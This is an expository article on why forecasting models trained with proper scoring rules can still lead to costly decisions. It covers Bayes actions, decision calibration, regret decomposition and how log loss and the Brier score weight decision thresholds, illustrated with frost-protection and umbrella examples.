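# Why probabilistic models trained with proper scoring rules can still lead to costly decisions

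## Forecasts, scoring rules and the argument that good scores give good decisions

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For example, a weather service might give a 30% chance of frost tonight, and a machine-learning model might assign probabilities to a range of wind speeds for tomorrow morning. People mostly want such forecasts to help them make decisions, such as whether to cover a crop or how much power to promise to the grid. Model developers usually know little about those decisions. They train the model to do well under a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. They choose a rule under which the true probabilities score better on average than any others.

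Models trained with proper scoring rules can lead their users into expensive mistakes, even though a short argument seems to show that such models will serve every decision maker well. The argument is valid, but training does not satisfy one of its premises.

### Acting on a forecast

The classical account of a decision, which *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out, starts from a set of possible outcomes, a family of probability distributions over them and a set of possible actions. To these it adds a cost function c(a, y), the cost of having taken action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The Bayes action under a forecast F is the action with the lowest expected cost when the outcome follows F:

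a(F) = the action a that minimises E[c(a, Y)], with Y drawn from F.

A fruit grower must decide each evening whether to protect the trees against frost. Protection costs 1, whatever the weather. Without protection, a frost costs L > 1 and a mild night costs nothing. If the forecast probability of frost is p, the expected cost is 1 with protection and pL without it, so the Bayes action is to protect whenever p exceeds 1/L. With L = 10, the threshold is 10%.

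The grower needs the probability because the most likely outcome alone can lead to the wrong decision. At p = 30% a mild night is more likely, but a grower with L = 10 who therefore goes without protection faces an expected cost of 3, when protection would have cost 1. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, measured how much this matters in practice at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They compared the Centre's single high-resolution forecast with its ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions, for rainfall above 5 mm over Europe in the summer of 2014. The share of simulations that show an event serves as its probability. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio of protection cost to loss. For users with a very low or very high ratio, the single forecast was worth no more than knowing how often such rain usually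 falls.

The same method applies to decisions with many possible actions. For example, a wind-farm operator must promise in advance how much power it will deliver. It earns more if it promises more, but pays a penalty if it delivers less than it promised. The Bayes action is the promise with the highest expected earnings after penalties, under the forecast.

### Proper scoring rules

Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when y happens, with lower scores better. (Part of the literature uses the opposite sign.) Let G be the true distribution. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than G itself:

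E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F, with Y drawn from G.

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if equality holds only for F = G, so every other forecast has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. McCarthy first stated the property clearly in 1956.

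Three strictly proper scoring rules are widely used. The last column of the table shows how much a forecast's expected score exceeds the expected score of the true distribution.

| Rule | Applies to | Score when y happens | Expected excess over the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | any outcome to which the forecast gives a probability or density p(y) | −log p(y) | Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth |
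| Brier score | a yes-or-no event, y = 1 or 0, with forecast probability p | (p − y)² | (p − q)², where q is the true probability |
| Energy score | one number or several at once | E‖Y − y‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖, with Y and Y′ independent draws from the forecast | half the energy distance, which is zero only if forecast and truth coincide |

For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the event has true probability q, the expected score of the forecast p is

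q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The expected Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, plus a term that the forecast doesn't affect. The best (lowest) expected score therefore comes from forecasting the true probability. If the true probability of frost is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%.

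For a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the energy score becomes the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. This is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every threshold x. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, uses the same expansion of the square to prove that the CRPS is also strictly proper.

The first term of the energy score is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome. On its own, it would favour a forecast that puts all its probability on the median. The second term offsets this by rewarding spread. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) introduced the rule in a more general form, with the distances raised to a power between 0 and 2. At a power of exactly 2, the score becomes the squared distance between the outcome and the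 forecast's mean. It is then proper but not strictly proper, since every forecast with the right mean scores equally well. Such a rule would be of little use to the grower, because a narrow and a wide temperature forecast, both centred on 3 °C, would score the same but imply very different chances of frost.

A scoring rule can look plausible without being proper. Lindgren's example adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Forecasters minimise this score by claiming complete certainty, even when they are uncertain, although it looks like a sensible penalty for both bias and vagueness.

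### Training, and models that produce samples

Developers train a model with a scoring rule by collecting pairs of inputs x and outcomes y, having the model make a forecast for each x, and adjusting its parameters to lower the average score. With log loss, this is maximum likelihood estimation. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that when forecasts depend on inputs, a strictly proper rule still has its lowest expected score exactly when the model's forecast for almost every input is the true distribution of the outcome given that input.

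Many recent forecasting systems are sample-based generative models, which produce samples from a forecast distribution without representing it explicitly. They take the input and random noise and output one possible outcome, and new noise gives another. In the simplest kind, the implicit generative model, a neural network turns noise into a sample in one pass. A diffusion model takes many steps. Training gradually adds noise to real outcomes, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a forecast, the model starts from noise and gradually removes it, guided by the input. The standard version estimates a single clean outcome at each step. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) uses a variant called distributional diffusion, in which the network produces samples of the clean outcome instead.

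Log loss is awkward for models that produce only samples, because it needs the predicted density at the observed outcome, which the samples do not provide. The energy score is appealing as a training loss largely because it can be estimated from distances alone. The average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of different samples, is an unbiased estimate of the score.

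Choosing an action from samples is just as direct. For each action one computes the cost it would have under every one of the M samples, takes the average and picks the action with the lowest:

a = the action that minimises (1/M) · (c(a, y₁) + … + c(a, y_M)).

With L = 10 and 50 samples, the grower counts the samples that fall below freezing and protects if there are more than five.

Too few samples can lead to a bad decision even when the model is perfect. Suppose L = 100, so the threshold is 1%, and the true probability of frost is 2%. The grower should protect, but ten samples from the true distribution will contain no frost about 82% of the time, and fifty samples about 36% of the time. Sampling error does less harm when the decision is smoother. On a synthetic task with a continuous choice of protection level, Raeth and Ludwig found that acting on ten samples instead of the model's full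 distribution raised the true expected cost by 2.4% for models trained on the energy score alone. Drawing more samples reduces this error, so it is much easier to fix than an error in the distribution itself.

### The ideal argument

With these definitions the case for training on a strictly proper scoring rule runs as follows.

1. The true distribution, and no other, minimises the expected score.
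2. Training minimises the expected score.
3. The Bayes action under the true distribution has the lowest expected cost that any action can have.
4. So a model trained on a strictly proper scoring rule leads to optimal decisions.

The cost function appears only in premise 3, and it can be any cost function. This makes the argument attractive, because if it held in full, one model could serve the fruit grower, the wind-farm operator and users nobody had anticipated, without its developers ever having to consider the cost of mistakes.

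Premise 1 restates strict properness. Premise 3 follows from the definition of the Bayes action, provided that the decision maker cares about average cost. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, explains why the true distribution is enough. The average cost splits into a separate problem for each observation, and the observation matters only through the distribution it implies for the unknown state. Someone who wants protection against bad outcomes rather than the best average would choose differently, but could still work out the choice from the true distribution. Premise 3 does not cover a distribution that is only close to the true one.

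Premise 2 fails. Raeth and Ludwig explain that training reaches only approximate local minima, because data and model capacity are limited and optimisation is stochastic, and that the loss carries no information about where the cost is sensitive. The first of these problems is common in machine learning. Training lowers the average score on a finite set of examples, which may include very few frosts. A network of a given size can represent only some distributions, and the true one may not be among them. The optimiser moves in small steps, each computed from a small random sample of examples, so it can settle at a point where small changes no longer help although a better solution exists elsewhere.

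These shortfalls can do more harm because the score and the cost may rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even though the cost is itself a proper score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) includes a proof that a loss is a proper scoring rule exactly when it is the loss that a decision maker incurs in some decision problem by acting optimally on the forecast. For the grower, that score is 1 if p exceeds 1/L and L times y otherwise. The true probability minimises the expected value of both this score and the Brier score, but that does not determine how either one ranks forecasts that miss the truth. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

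A model with a better score can lead to worse decisions. Let L = 10, so that the grower should protect the trees whenever the probability of frost exceeds 10%. Suppose the true probability is 12% on half the nights and 50% on the other half, so the grower should protect every night. Model A forecasts 8% and 50%, while model B forecasts 12% and 70%. A has a much better Brier score, with an average excess over the score of the true probabilities of 0.0008, compared with 0.02 for B. B's error doesn't change the decision, because the grower should protect at both 50% and 70%. But A's 8% forecast is below the threshold, so the grower leaves the trees uncovered on the 12% nights. The expected cost on those nights is 1.2, whereas protection would have cost 1. The difference of 0.2 is the regret on those nights, which is the extra expected cost of acting on the forecast instead of the true distribution.

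A weaker form of the ideal argument does hold. The grower has regret only if the forecast p and the true probability q lie on opposite sides of 1/L. The regret is then |qL − 1|, which is at most L times |p − q|. Regret therefore never exceeds L times the square root of the Brier excess, so a model whose score is close enough to the minimum has little regret, but how close it must be depends on L. If L is 1,000, a forecast of zero for an event with a true probability of 1% has a Brier excess of only 0.0001, but it leads the grower to skip protection that costs 1 and face an expected loss of 10.

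Operational-scale weather models show a similar pattern. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, compared the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with a diffusion model on forecasts for 2021. The two had similar CRPS values for temperature, but which one better anticipated the costs of frost protection depended on the temperature at which the plants die and on the cost of a missed frost relative to that of needless protection.

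## What it means for a model to be miscalibrated for a decision

A grower could find model A's error from records, without knowing the true probability of frost on any night, because frost comes on 12% of the nights when A forecasts 8%. Model B has the same kind of error, since frost comes on only half of the nights when it forecasts 70%, but B's error costs this grower nothing. Both models are miscalibrated, and the grower needs the cost function to tell which miscalibration does harm.

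### Calibration and distribution calibration

A model of a yes-or-no event is calibrated if, for every probability p it gives, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given that probability. Distribution calibration extends this to outcomes with more than two values by requiring that, among the cases that receive the forecast F, the outcomes follow the distribution F.

A calibrated model can still be far from the truth about individual cases. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated model may give a 60% chance of rain on a day when another gives 30%. The two models sort days into different groups, and each model's probabilities match how often it rains within its own groups.

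Even so, if the forecast is distribution calibrated, a user who has only the forecast can do no better than to trust it. Simeone gives a short proof. Across all cases with the forecast F, outcomes follow F, so the average cost of any action equals the expected cost that the user computes from F. The Bayes action has the lowest computed cost, so it also has the lowest average cost in practice. This holds for every cost function, and the user can also work out in advance what the chosen action will cost on average.

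Distribution calibration would be a good substitute for the true distribution if developers could achieve it. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that the obstacle is the number of different forecasts a model can make. A model that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions produces a list of seven numbers for each patient, and to check its calibration, a developer needs enough patients who received each list. The number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. A model that forecasts a whole temperature distribution may never produce the same forecast twice.

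### Decision calibration over a class of cost functions

Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a condition that ignores differences between forecasts unless they could change a decision. It starts from a class of cost functions, such as those of all the hospitals that might buy a diagnostic model. Write F for the model's forecast in a given case and δ for a decision rule, which turns a forecast into an action. The model is decision calibrated for the class if

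E[c(δ(F), Ŷ)] = E[c(δ(F), Y)]

for every cost function c in the class and every rule δ that picks the Bayes action for some cost function in the class with the same set of actions. Here Ŷ is a draw from the forecast, Y is the real outcome, and both averages run over all cases. The left side is the cost that a user can compute before seeing any outcomes, and the right side is the cost that the user then incurs. (The most general version of the definition leaves the set of rules open.)

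The definition pairs each hospital's cost function with every hospital's rule. Suppose a hospital has cost function c and Bayes rule δ, while another hospital uses the rule δ′. Under c, the predicted cost of δ is no higher than that of δ′, because δ always picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. Decision calibration makes both predictions correct on average, so the average incurred cost of δ is no higher either. The hospital thus knows its average cost in advance and knows that it could not lower this cost by adopting another hospital's rule. Zhao and colleagues call the guarantee about other rules "no regret", but it only compares rules that use the same forecasts, so acting on the true distribution might still lead to a much lower average cost.

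A larger class of loss functions makes decision calibration a stronger condition. If the class contains every possible loss function, decision calibration is the same as distribution calibration. Confidence calibration, a common check on image classifiers, corresponds to a much smaller class. It requires that when the model gives its most likely label a probability of 80%, that label is right 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either choose a label or decline to answer for a fixed loss. Confidence calibration therefore gives both guarantees to those users, but not to a hospital that has to choose between treatments.

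Their main result concerns all cost functions with K actions, for some moderate K. Each Bayes rule in this class divides the possible forecasts into K regions, one for each action, with flat boundaries between them. The model is decision calibrated if and only if the average forecast matches the average outcome in every region of every such division. The number of cases needed to check this grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcome classes. To repair a model that fails, the developer finds the division with the largest mismatch, shifts the forecasts in each region by that region's average error, and repeats until no large mismatch remains.

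Zhao and colleagues tested the repair on images of skin lesions, using a neural network that was about 90% accurate. For a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, the incurred cost was generally much higher than the predicted cost before the repair and almost equal to it afterwards. They then drew 500 random cost functions with three actions each. The gap between predicted and incurred cost shrank again, but the incurred cost fell only slightly, so the decisions were only slightly better.

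### One cost function: the cost gap and regret

Later work narrowed the definition. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, pair each cost function only with its own Bayes action, because they found no convincing reason to let the two vary independently. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, consider one cost function at a time, and Raeth and Ludwig keep this version in their 2026 work on decision-aware training. With a(F) for the Bayes action, their condition is

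E[c(a(F), Ŷ)] = E[c(a(F), Y)].

The cost gap is the absolute difference between the two sides.

This is a much weaker condition. One cost function has only one Bayes rule, so there are no other rules to compare, and only the guarantee about the predicted cost remains. Derr and colleagues use "extremely weak" to describe a closely related condition, which requires an estimate of the lowest expected cost to be right only on average. They also consider a standard family of cost functions, one for each decision threshold between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no event and a model with finitely many forecast values, they show that a zero cost gap for every function in this family, rather than for just one, is equivalent to ordinary calibration.

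The cost gap captures one way a model can fail its user, by misjudging the cost of the chosen action. Let L = 10 again, and suppose a model forecasts 5% on nights when the probability of frost is 8%. Both are below the 10% threshold, so the grower is right to leave the trees uncovered. But the grower expects to lose an average of 0.5 a night and actually loses 0.8. Derr and colleagues explain a zero gap in terms of fair insurance, where an insurer who charged users their predicted cost would break even in the long run. Here the insurer would lose 0.3 a night. This error matters to anyone who has to budget for losses, even when every decision is right.

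It is often worse for a user to take a more expensive action than the model's own outputs, properly relabelled, would have suggested. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show how to measure this. Let r(p) be the actual frequency of the event among cases with forecast p. Replacing every forecast p with r(p) leads to the best decisions that anyone can make from the forecasts alone. The calibration regret is the extra cost of acting on p instead. The grower can compute it in the same way as regret, with r(p) in place of the true probability. Model A's regret of 0.2 after its 8% forecasts is all calibration regret, and model B has none. (The largest calibration regret of any decision maker with bounded payoffs is the calibration decision loss.)

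Relabelling can't help if the model gives the same forecast to cases that call for different actions. For example, if frost is impossible on half the nights and has a 20% probability on the other half, a model that always forecasts 10% is perfectly calibrated. If protecting the crop costs 0.15 and frost causes a loss of 1 when the crop is unprotected, the threshold for protecting is 15%, so a grower using this model never protects and pays 0.10 a night on average. A grower who could distinguish the two kinds of night would protect only on the risky ones and pay 0.075. The difference of 0.025 is the grouping regret, while the cost gap and the calibration regret are both zero.

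Total regret is the sum of calibration regret and grouping regret. The cost gap is not part of this sum.

Grouping regret is difficult to measure because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound it using the variance v of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast, which one can estimate by dividing the inputs into regions and comparing frequencies. For a calibrated forecast r below the threshold t, and a loss of 1, grouping regret is at least v − r(t − r) and at most

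½ · (√(v + (t − r)²) − (t − r)).

In the example, v is 0.01, so the bounds are 0.005 and 0.031, and the actual value of 0.025 lies between them. The upper bound is largest when the forecast lies on the threshold, where even small differences between cases change which action is best.

In practice, common calibration measures are a poor guide to either kind of regret. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, with eleven decision thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of calibration regret was closely related to how much users gained from recalibration (squared correlation 0.88). Standard calibration errors, which compare forecasts with frequencies without accounting for the threshold, were very poorly related to that gain. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from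 forecasts to frequencies. Larger gains came from retraining the model's last layer, or from training a second model on the inputs and the first model's forecasts. Both methods can separate cases that the original model had grouped together.

### When a zero cost gap hides a bad decision

Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 0.3 and getting wet costs 1. The true chance of rain is 10% every day, but the forecast is always 50%. The user carries the umbrella because, according to the forecast, going without it has an expected cost of 0.5. Carrying it costs 0.3 whatever the weather, so the predicted and incurred costs are equal and the cost gap is zero. But going without the umbrella would have cost 0.1 on average, so the regret is 0.2. All of it is calibration regret, because relabelling the 50% forecast as 10% would remove it.

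This forecast is perfectly decision calibrated under the single-cost definition, because its error affects only the predicted cost of the action the user did not take. The original definition detects the error once the class includes, for example, a second user for whom an umbrella costs 0.6. That user takes no umbrella and expects an average cost of 0.5, but incurs an average of 0.1.

The cost gap also depends on how one specifies the costs. Subtracting 0.3 from the cost of both actions whenever it rains changes no decision and no regret, because the difference between the actions stays the same. But carrying the umbrella now costs 0.3 on dry days and nothing on wet ones, so the 50% forecast implies an average cost of 0.15, while the user incurs 0.27. The gap rises from 0 to 0.12. Derr and colleagues note that several cost functions can lead to the same decisions, and that a model may be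 decision calibrated for some of them but not others.

In both papers, Raeth and Ludwig compute the gap differently from their own definition. They take the absolute difference between predicted and incurred cost in each case, then average these differences. They do this because averaging the costs first can hide poor individual forecasts. That concern is reasonable, but a single outcome can't show whether an expected cost was right. A perfect forecast of 10% implies a cost of 0.1 for going without the umbrella, but the cost on any one day is either 0 or 1. The table compares four forecasts for the user who pays 0.3, when the true chance of rain is 10%.

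| Forecast | Action | Predicted cost | Average incurred cost | Cost gap | Regret | Mean absolute gap per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | go without | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% (the truth) | go without | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 20% | go without | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 50% | carry umbrella | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

On the per-case measure, the perfect forecast gets 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while the only forecast that leads to a bad decision gets 0, the best possible value. For any forecast p that leads the user to go without an umbrella, the measure equals 0.1 + 0.8p, so among these forecasts it is lowest at 0%. The measure is therefore not a proper score, and a model can improve on it by becoming overconfident.

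A lower value of this measure may therefore mean that the predicted costs are more accurate, but it may also mean that the model is overconfident or leads to actions whose costs vary less. Raeth and Ludwig saw an example of this in a wind-power task where the operator can switch off the turbines at a small constant cost. The gap for that action is always zero, and at long lead times the average gap fell as higher penalties made switching off more common. At some lead times, the weather model with the smaller gap had the higher incurred cost. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that aggregation effects and limited data explain this, but the measure could produce such reversals without either.

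Raeth and Ludwig later report that putting the cost into the training loss improved decision calibration by 22% for a wind farm in very strong winds, and by about 15% for frost protection. Both figures use the per-case measure, so neither shows that users could predict their average costs better. The 22% also covers only cases in which the wind turned out very strong. A model that forecasts strong winds too often can look better on such cases and still be worse overall. The incurred cost over all cases is a safer guide because it is a proper score, and it stayed about the same in both tasks.

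A sounder way to check predicted costs is to compare average predicted and actual costs within groups defined before the outcomes are known, such as regions or seasons. For a single decision maker, grouping cases by the action taken is especially useful.

### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Grouping cases by the action the user takes gives a stronger version of decision calibration, even for one cost function. Within each group, the average forecast probability of each outcome must equal the frequency of that outcome. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) use this version in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, taking it from earlier work by Noarov and colleagues. The umbrella forecast fails this test because the average forecast is 50% and it rains on 10% of days.

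Expected costs are linear in the probabilities, so if the test holds, the predicted average cost within each group is right for every action, including those the user did not take. The chosen action has the lowest predicted cost in each case, so replacing it with another action throughout its group would not lower the average cost.

The user might still gain by changing the action in only some of the cases. Let L = 10, and suppose a model forecasts a 4% chance of frost on half the nights and 8% on the rest, while the true probabilities are 0% and 12%. The grower never protects. The average forecast and the frequency of frost are both 6%, so the model passes the test, and protecting every night would raise the average cost from 0.6 to 1. But protecting only after the 8% forecasts would lower it to 0.5.

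A grower without records cannot know this. Kiyani and colleagues consider a decision maker in this position, who knows which calibration conditions a model satisfies but nothing else about how its forecasts relate to outcomes, and who wants the policy with the best average result in the worst situation those conditions allow. They show that if the conditions include the test for each action, that policy is to trust the forecast and take the Bayes action.

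The calibration conditions fix the average outcome among the cases assigned to each action, so this policy's average loss equals its predicted loss in every situation the conditions allow. In one of those situations, the forecasts are fully calibrated and no other policy has a lower loss. Therefore, no other policy can have a lower loss in its own worst situation. Adding further calibration conditions does not change this result, and a single model can satisfy the conditions for many decision makers at once.

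With fewer guarantees, a cautious decision maker should sometimes not act on the forecast. Many developers recalibrate by bins, making the average forecast match the frequency of the event within ranges such as 0–20%. Suppose the forecasts in this bin average 8% and tonight's forecast of frost is 15%. A grower with L = 10 who trusts the forecast will protect the trees. The robust policy is to act on the bin's average of 8% and leave the trees uncovered, because the guarantee allows frost to be equally likely on every night in the bin. If one bin covers all forecasts, the robust policy is to ignore the forecast and act on the overall frequency.

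Ordinary training can guarantee, without recalibration, that a network's errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. This weak guarantee holds if the network ends in a linear layer and training on squared error reaches a point where the gradient of the expected loss is zero. Kiyani and colleagues worked out the robust policy for this guarantee and tested it on two datasets. In one task, a bike-sharing operator chooses between three levels of capacity before knowing how many riders will come. On ordinary test data, trusting the forecast gave the operator an average payoff of 0.474, and the robust policy gave 0.463. They then changed the distribution of outcomes to do the most harm to an operator who trusts the forecast, while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts. Under this distribution, trusting the forecast gave 0.393, and the robust policy gave 0.412.

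In the other task, on housing investments, the robust policy reduced the payoff from 0.216 to 0.207 on ordinary data and raised it from 0.155 to 0.166 under the most harmful change. Across the two tasks, the robust policy lowered the payoff by 2% to 4% in normal conditions and raised it by 5% to 7% in bad ones. It is therefore mainly worth considering for users who expect conditions to change and can't have the model recalibrated for their own decision.

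## How a scoring rule decides which errors matter

Limited data, model size and optimisation leave every trained model with some errors. The scoring rule affects which ones remain, because training lowers the average score most by correcting the errors that add most to it. In the frost example, model A had a much better Brier score than model B, even though A's small error cost the grower money and B's large error cost nothing. The exact explanation for such rankings, for yes-or-no events, is that every proper score adds up the regret of decision makers with different thresholds, and scores differ only in how they weight those thresholds.

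### A proper score as a weighted sum of regrets

To put growers with different losses on one scale, divide all costs by L. An unprotected frost then costs 1, and protection costs t = 1/L, the grower's threshold. With forecast p and true probability q, the regret becomes

R_t(p, q) = |q − t| if t lies between p and q, and 0 otherwise.

Now take any smooth proper score S. When the true probability is q, the forecast p has the expected score

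q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0).

For a fixed p, this is a straight line in q. Let H(q) be the lowest expected score that any forecast can have when the true probability is q. Since S is proper, the forecast q achieves it. The line for p therefore never falls below the curve H and touches it at q = p, which makes it the tangent to H at p. The excess score of p over the truth is the height of this tangent above the curve:

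excess(p, q) = H(p) + H′(p)(q − p) − H(q).

Savage published this form in 1971. The height depends on how sharply H bends between p and q, and Taylor's theorem expresses it as an integral:

excess(p, q) = ∫ (q − t) w(t) dt, from t = p to t = q, with w(t) = −H″(t).

The weight w(t) is never negative, because H is a minimum of straight lines and so can only bend downwards. Within the range of integration, the distance from t to q is the regret R_t. The result is

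excess(p, q) = ∫ R_t(p, q) w(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

Conversely, any non-negative weight function defines a proper score, which is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds gets some weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the integral to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and credits Schervish with recognising in 1989 that it runs over decision problems with different cost ratios. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) extends the formula to curves with kinks, so that it also covers the cost of a single decision maker.

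| Score | Lowest expected score H(q) | Weight on threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | q(1 − q) | 2 at every threshold |
| Log loss | −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) | 1/(t(1 − t)) |
| Cost of one decision maker with threshold s | the smaller of q and s | all of it at t = s |

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine forecasts, checks the log-loss row numerically. It computes each combination rule's excess log loss twice, once from simulated bets and once by integrating extra costs over all thresholds. The results agree to four decimal places. For simple averaging in one simulated setting, both are 0.0891 bits per round.

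The formula explains why the Brier score ranks model A above model B. A forecasts 8% when the truth is 12%, which harms only decision makers with thresholds between 8% and 12%. B forecasts 70% when the truth is 50%, which harms those with thresholds between 50% and 70%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and B's error affects a wider range of them and causes larger regrets. A score with enough weight on thresholds around 10% would rank B higher.

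Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting each model's average cost against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is lower at every threshold, that model scores better under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the scoring rule gives to each threshold.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, replace the weighted sum with a maximum. They measure one model's largest advantage over another across all decision problems of a standard size, and show that searching over a single threshold is enough to find it. This measure suits a provider who knows nothing about its users, but it can still mislead a particular user. For example, A's largest advantage over B is five times B's over A, but the grower with L = 10 should still choose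 B.

### How log loss and the Brier score treat rare events

Log loss gives the thresholds between 0.1% and 1% about as much total weight as those between 1% and 10%, while the Brier score gives the lower range a tenth as much. Log loss is therefore much more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. At the extreme, it assigns an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for an event that can happen. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a description of this mistake as "an unforgivable sin" under log loss, but the grower's regret from such a forecast is finite.

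These weights apply to costs measured in units of the loss, so a city and a smallholder with the same threshold count equally. The weights change when costs are measured in units of the protection cost, which is useful for comparing growers who pay the same for protection but stand to lose different amounts. Regret in the new units is R_t divided by t, so the weights must be multiplied by t. The Brier weight becomes 2t, which is close to zero for rare and very costly events. The log-loss weight becomes 1/(1 − t), which is nearly constant for small thresholds.

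*GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's diffusion weather model, criticises the Brier score for putting much of its weight on thresholds that are irrelevant in practice. *GenCast* gives 0.01 to 0.2 as typical ratios of protection cost to loss for severe weather, and only 19% of the Brier score's weight falls in that range.

Classification accuracy is more extreme, because it puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%. It is also very common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. More than half of the papers at two of them, ICML and FAccT, used accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

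### A harmful error with a good score

Suppose that protection costs 1 and an unprotected frost costs 200, so the threshold is 0.5%. The table compares two errors.

| | Mild night | Cold night |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of frost | 1% | 50% |
| Forecast | 0.1% | 40% |
| Excess log loss | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Excess Brier score | 0.00008 | 0.01 |
| Action under the forecast | no protection | protection |
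| Expected cost | 2 | 1 |
| Expected cost under the true probability | 1 | 1 |

The error doubles the grower's expected cost on the mild night but changes nothing on the cold night, because the grower should protect at both 40% and 50%. Yet both scores penalise the cold-night error more, log loss by a factor of about 1.5 and the Brier score by a factor of more than 120. The extra penalty reflects the regret of people with thresholds between 40% and 50%, whose decisions the error would change. That is reasonable in a score meant for everyone, but it doesn't help this grower.

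Even log loss, which weights small thresholds heavily, penalises the harmless error more than the one that harms this grower. If both kinds of night are equally common and a model has the capacity to correct only one error, training on either score favours correcting the harmless one.

### How often each kind of input occurs

Training minimises the average score over the data, so how often each kind of input appears also affects which errors training corrects. In their work on decision-aware training, Raeth and Ludwig describe the training signal as proportional to the density of the data.

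Suppose one night in ten is mild and the rest are cold, with the same forecasts as before. The mild nights then contribute 0.0014 to the average excess log loss, and the cold nights contribute 0.0184. Reducing the excess on cold nights by a tenth therefore lowers the training loss more than removing the error on mild nights. With the Brier score, the mild nights contribute less than a thousandth of the average excess. But they account for all of the grower's regret, which averages 0.1 a night.

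It is reasonable for the average score to count common nights more than rare ones, since the grower's average cost does too. But the average score multiplies each night's frequency by its excess score, while the grower's average regret multiplies it by that night's regret. A rare situation with very high stakes can therefore dominate the average cost and barely affect the average score.

Wind turbines, for example, shut down for safety in very strong winds, so their output falls from its maximum to zero. At the North Sea site that Raeth and Ludwig studied, such winds made up about 5% of observations, but failing to anticipate them led to the largest penalties. In their Berlin frost task, by contrast, about a quarter of the winter observations were below freezing, so ordinary training already included many examples near the temperature that mattered.

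### What a low log loss guarantees

A low enough log loss does protect every decision maker. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, prove a bound for rewards between 0 and 1. For costs between 0 and B, it becomes

regret ≤ B · √(2 × excess log loss).

The bound holds for any number of outcomes and actions, and also for averages over many inputs. To prove it, let D be the largest difference between the forecast and true probabilities of any event. For any fixed action, the expected costs under the forecast and true distributions differ by at most B·D. At worst, the forecast underestimates the expected cost of the chosen action by B·D and overestimates that of the best action by the same amount, so regret is at most 2B·D. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at most the square root of half the excess log loss, which gives the bound.

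For a yes-or-no event, Pinsker's inequality follows from the threshold weights. The log-loss weight 1/(t(1 − t)) is at least 4 everywhere, twice the Brier weight, so the excess log loss is at least twice the excess Brier score. Twice the excess Brier score is 2(p − q)², which equals 2D² because D is |p − q|. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) describes a related result by Zhang, in which excess log loss bounds the square of a classifier's excess error rate.

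In the example, B is 200 and the bound is very loose. It allows a regret of 33.5 on the mild night, although the actual regret is 1, and 40.4 on the cold night, although the actual regret is zero. No forecast could cause a regret above 1 on the mild night, since going without protection has an expected cost of only 2.

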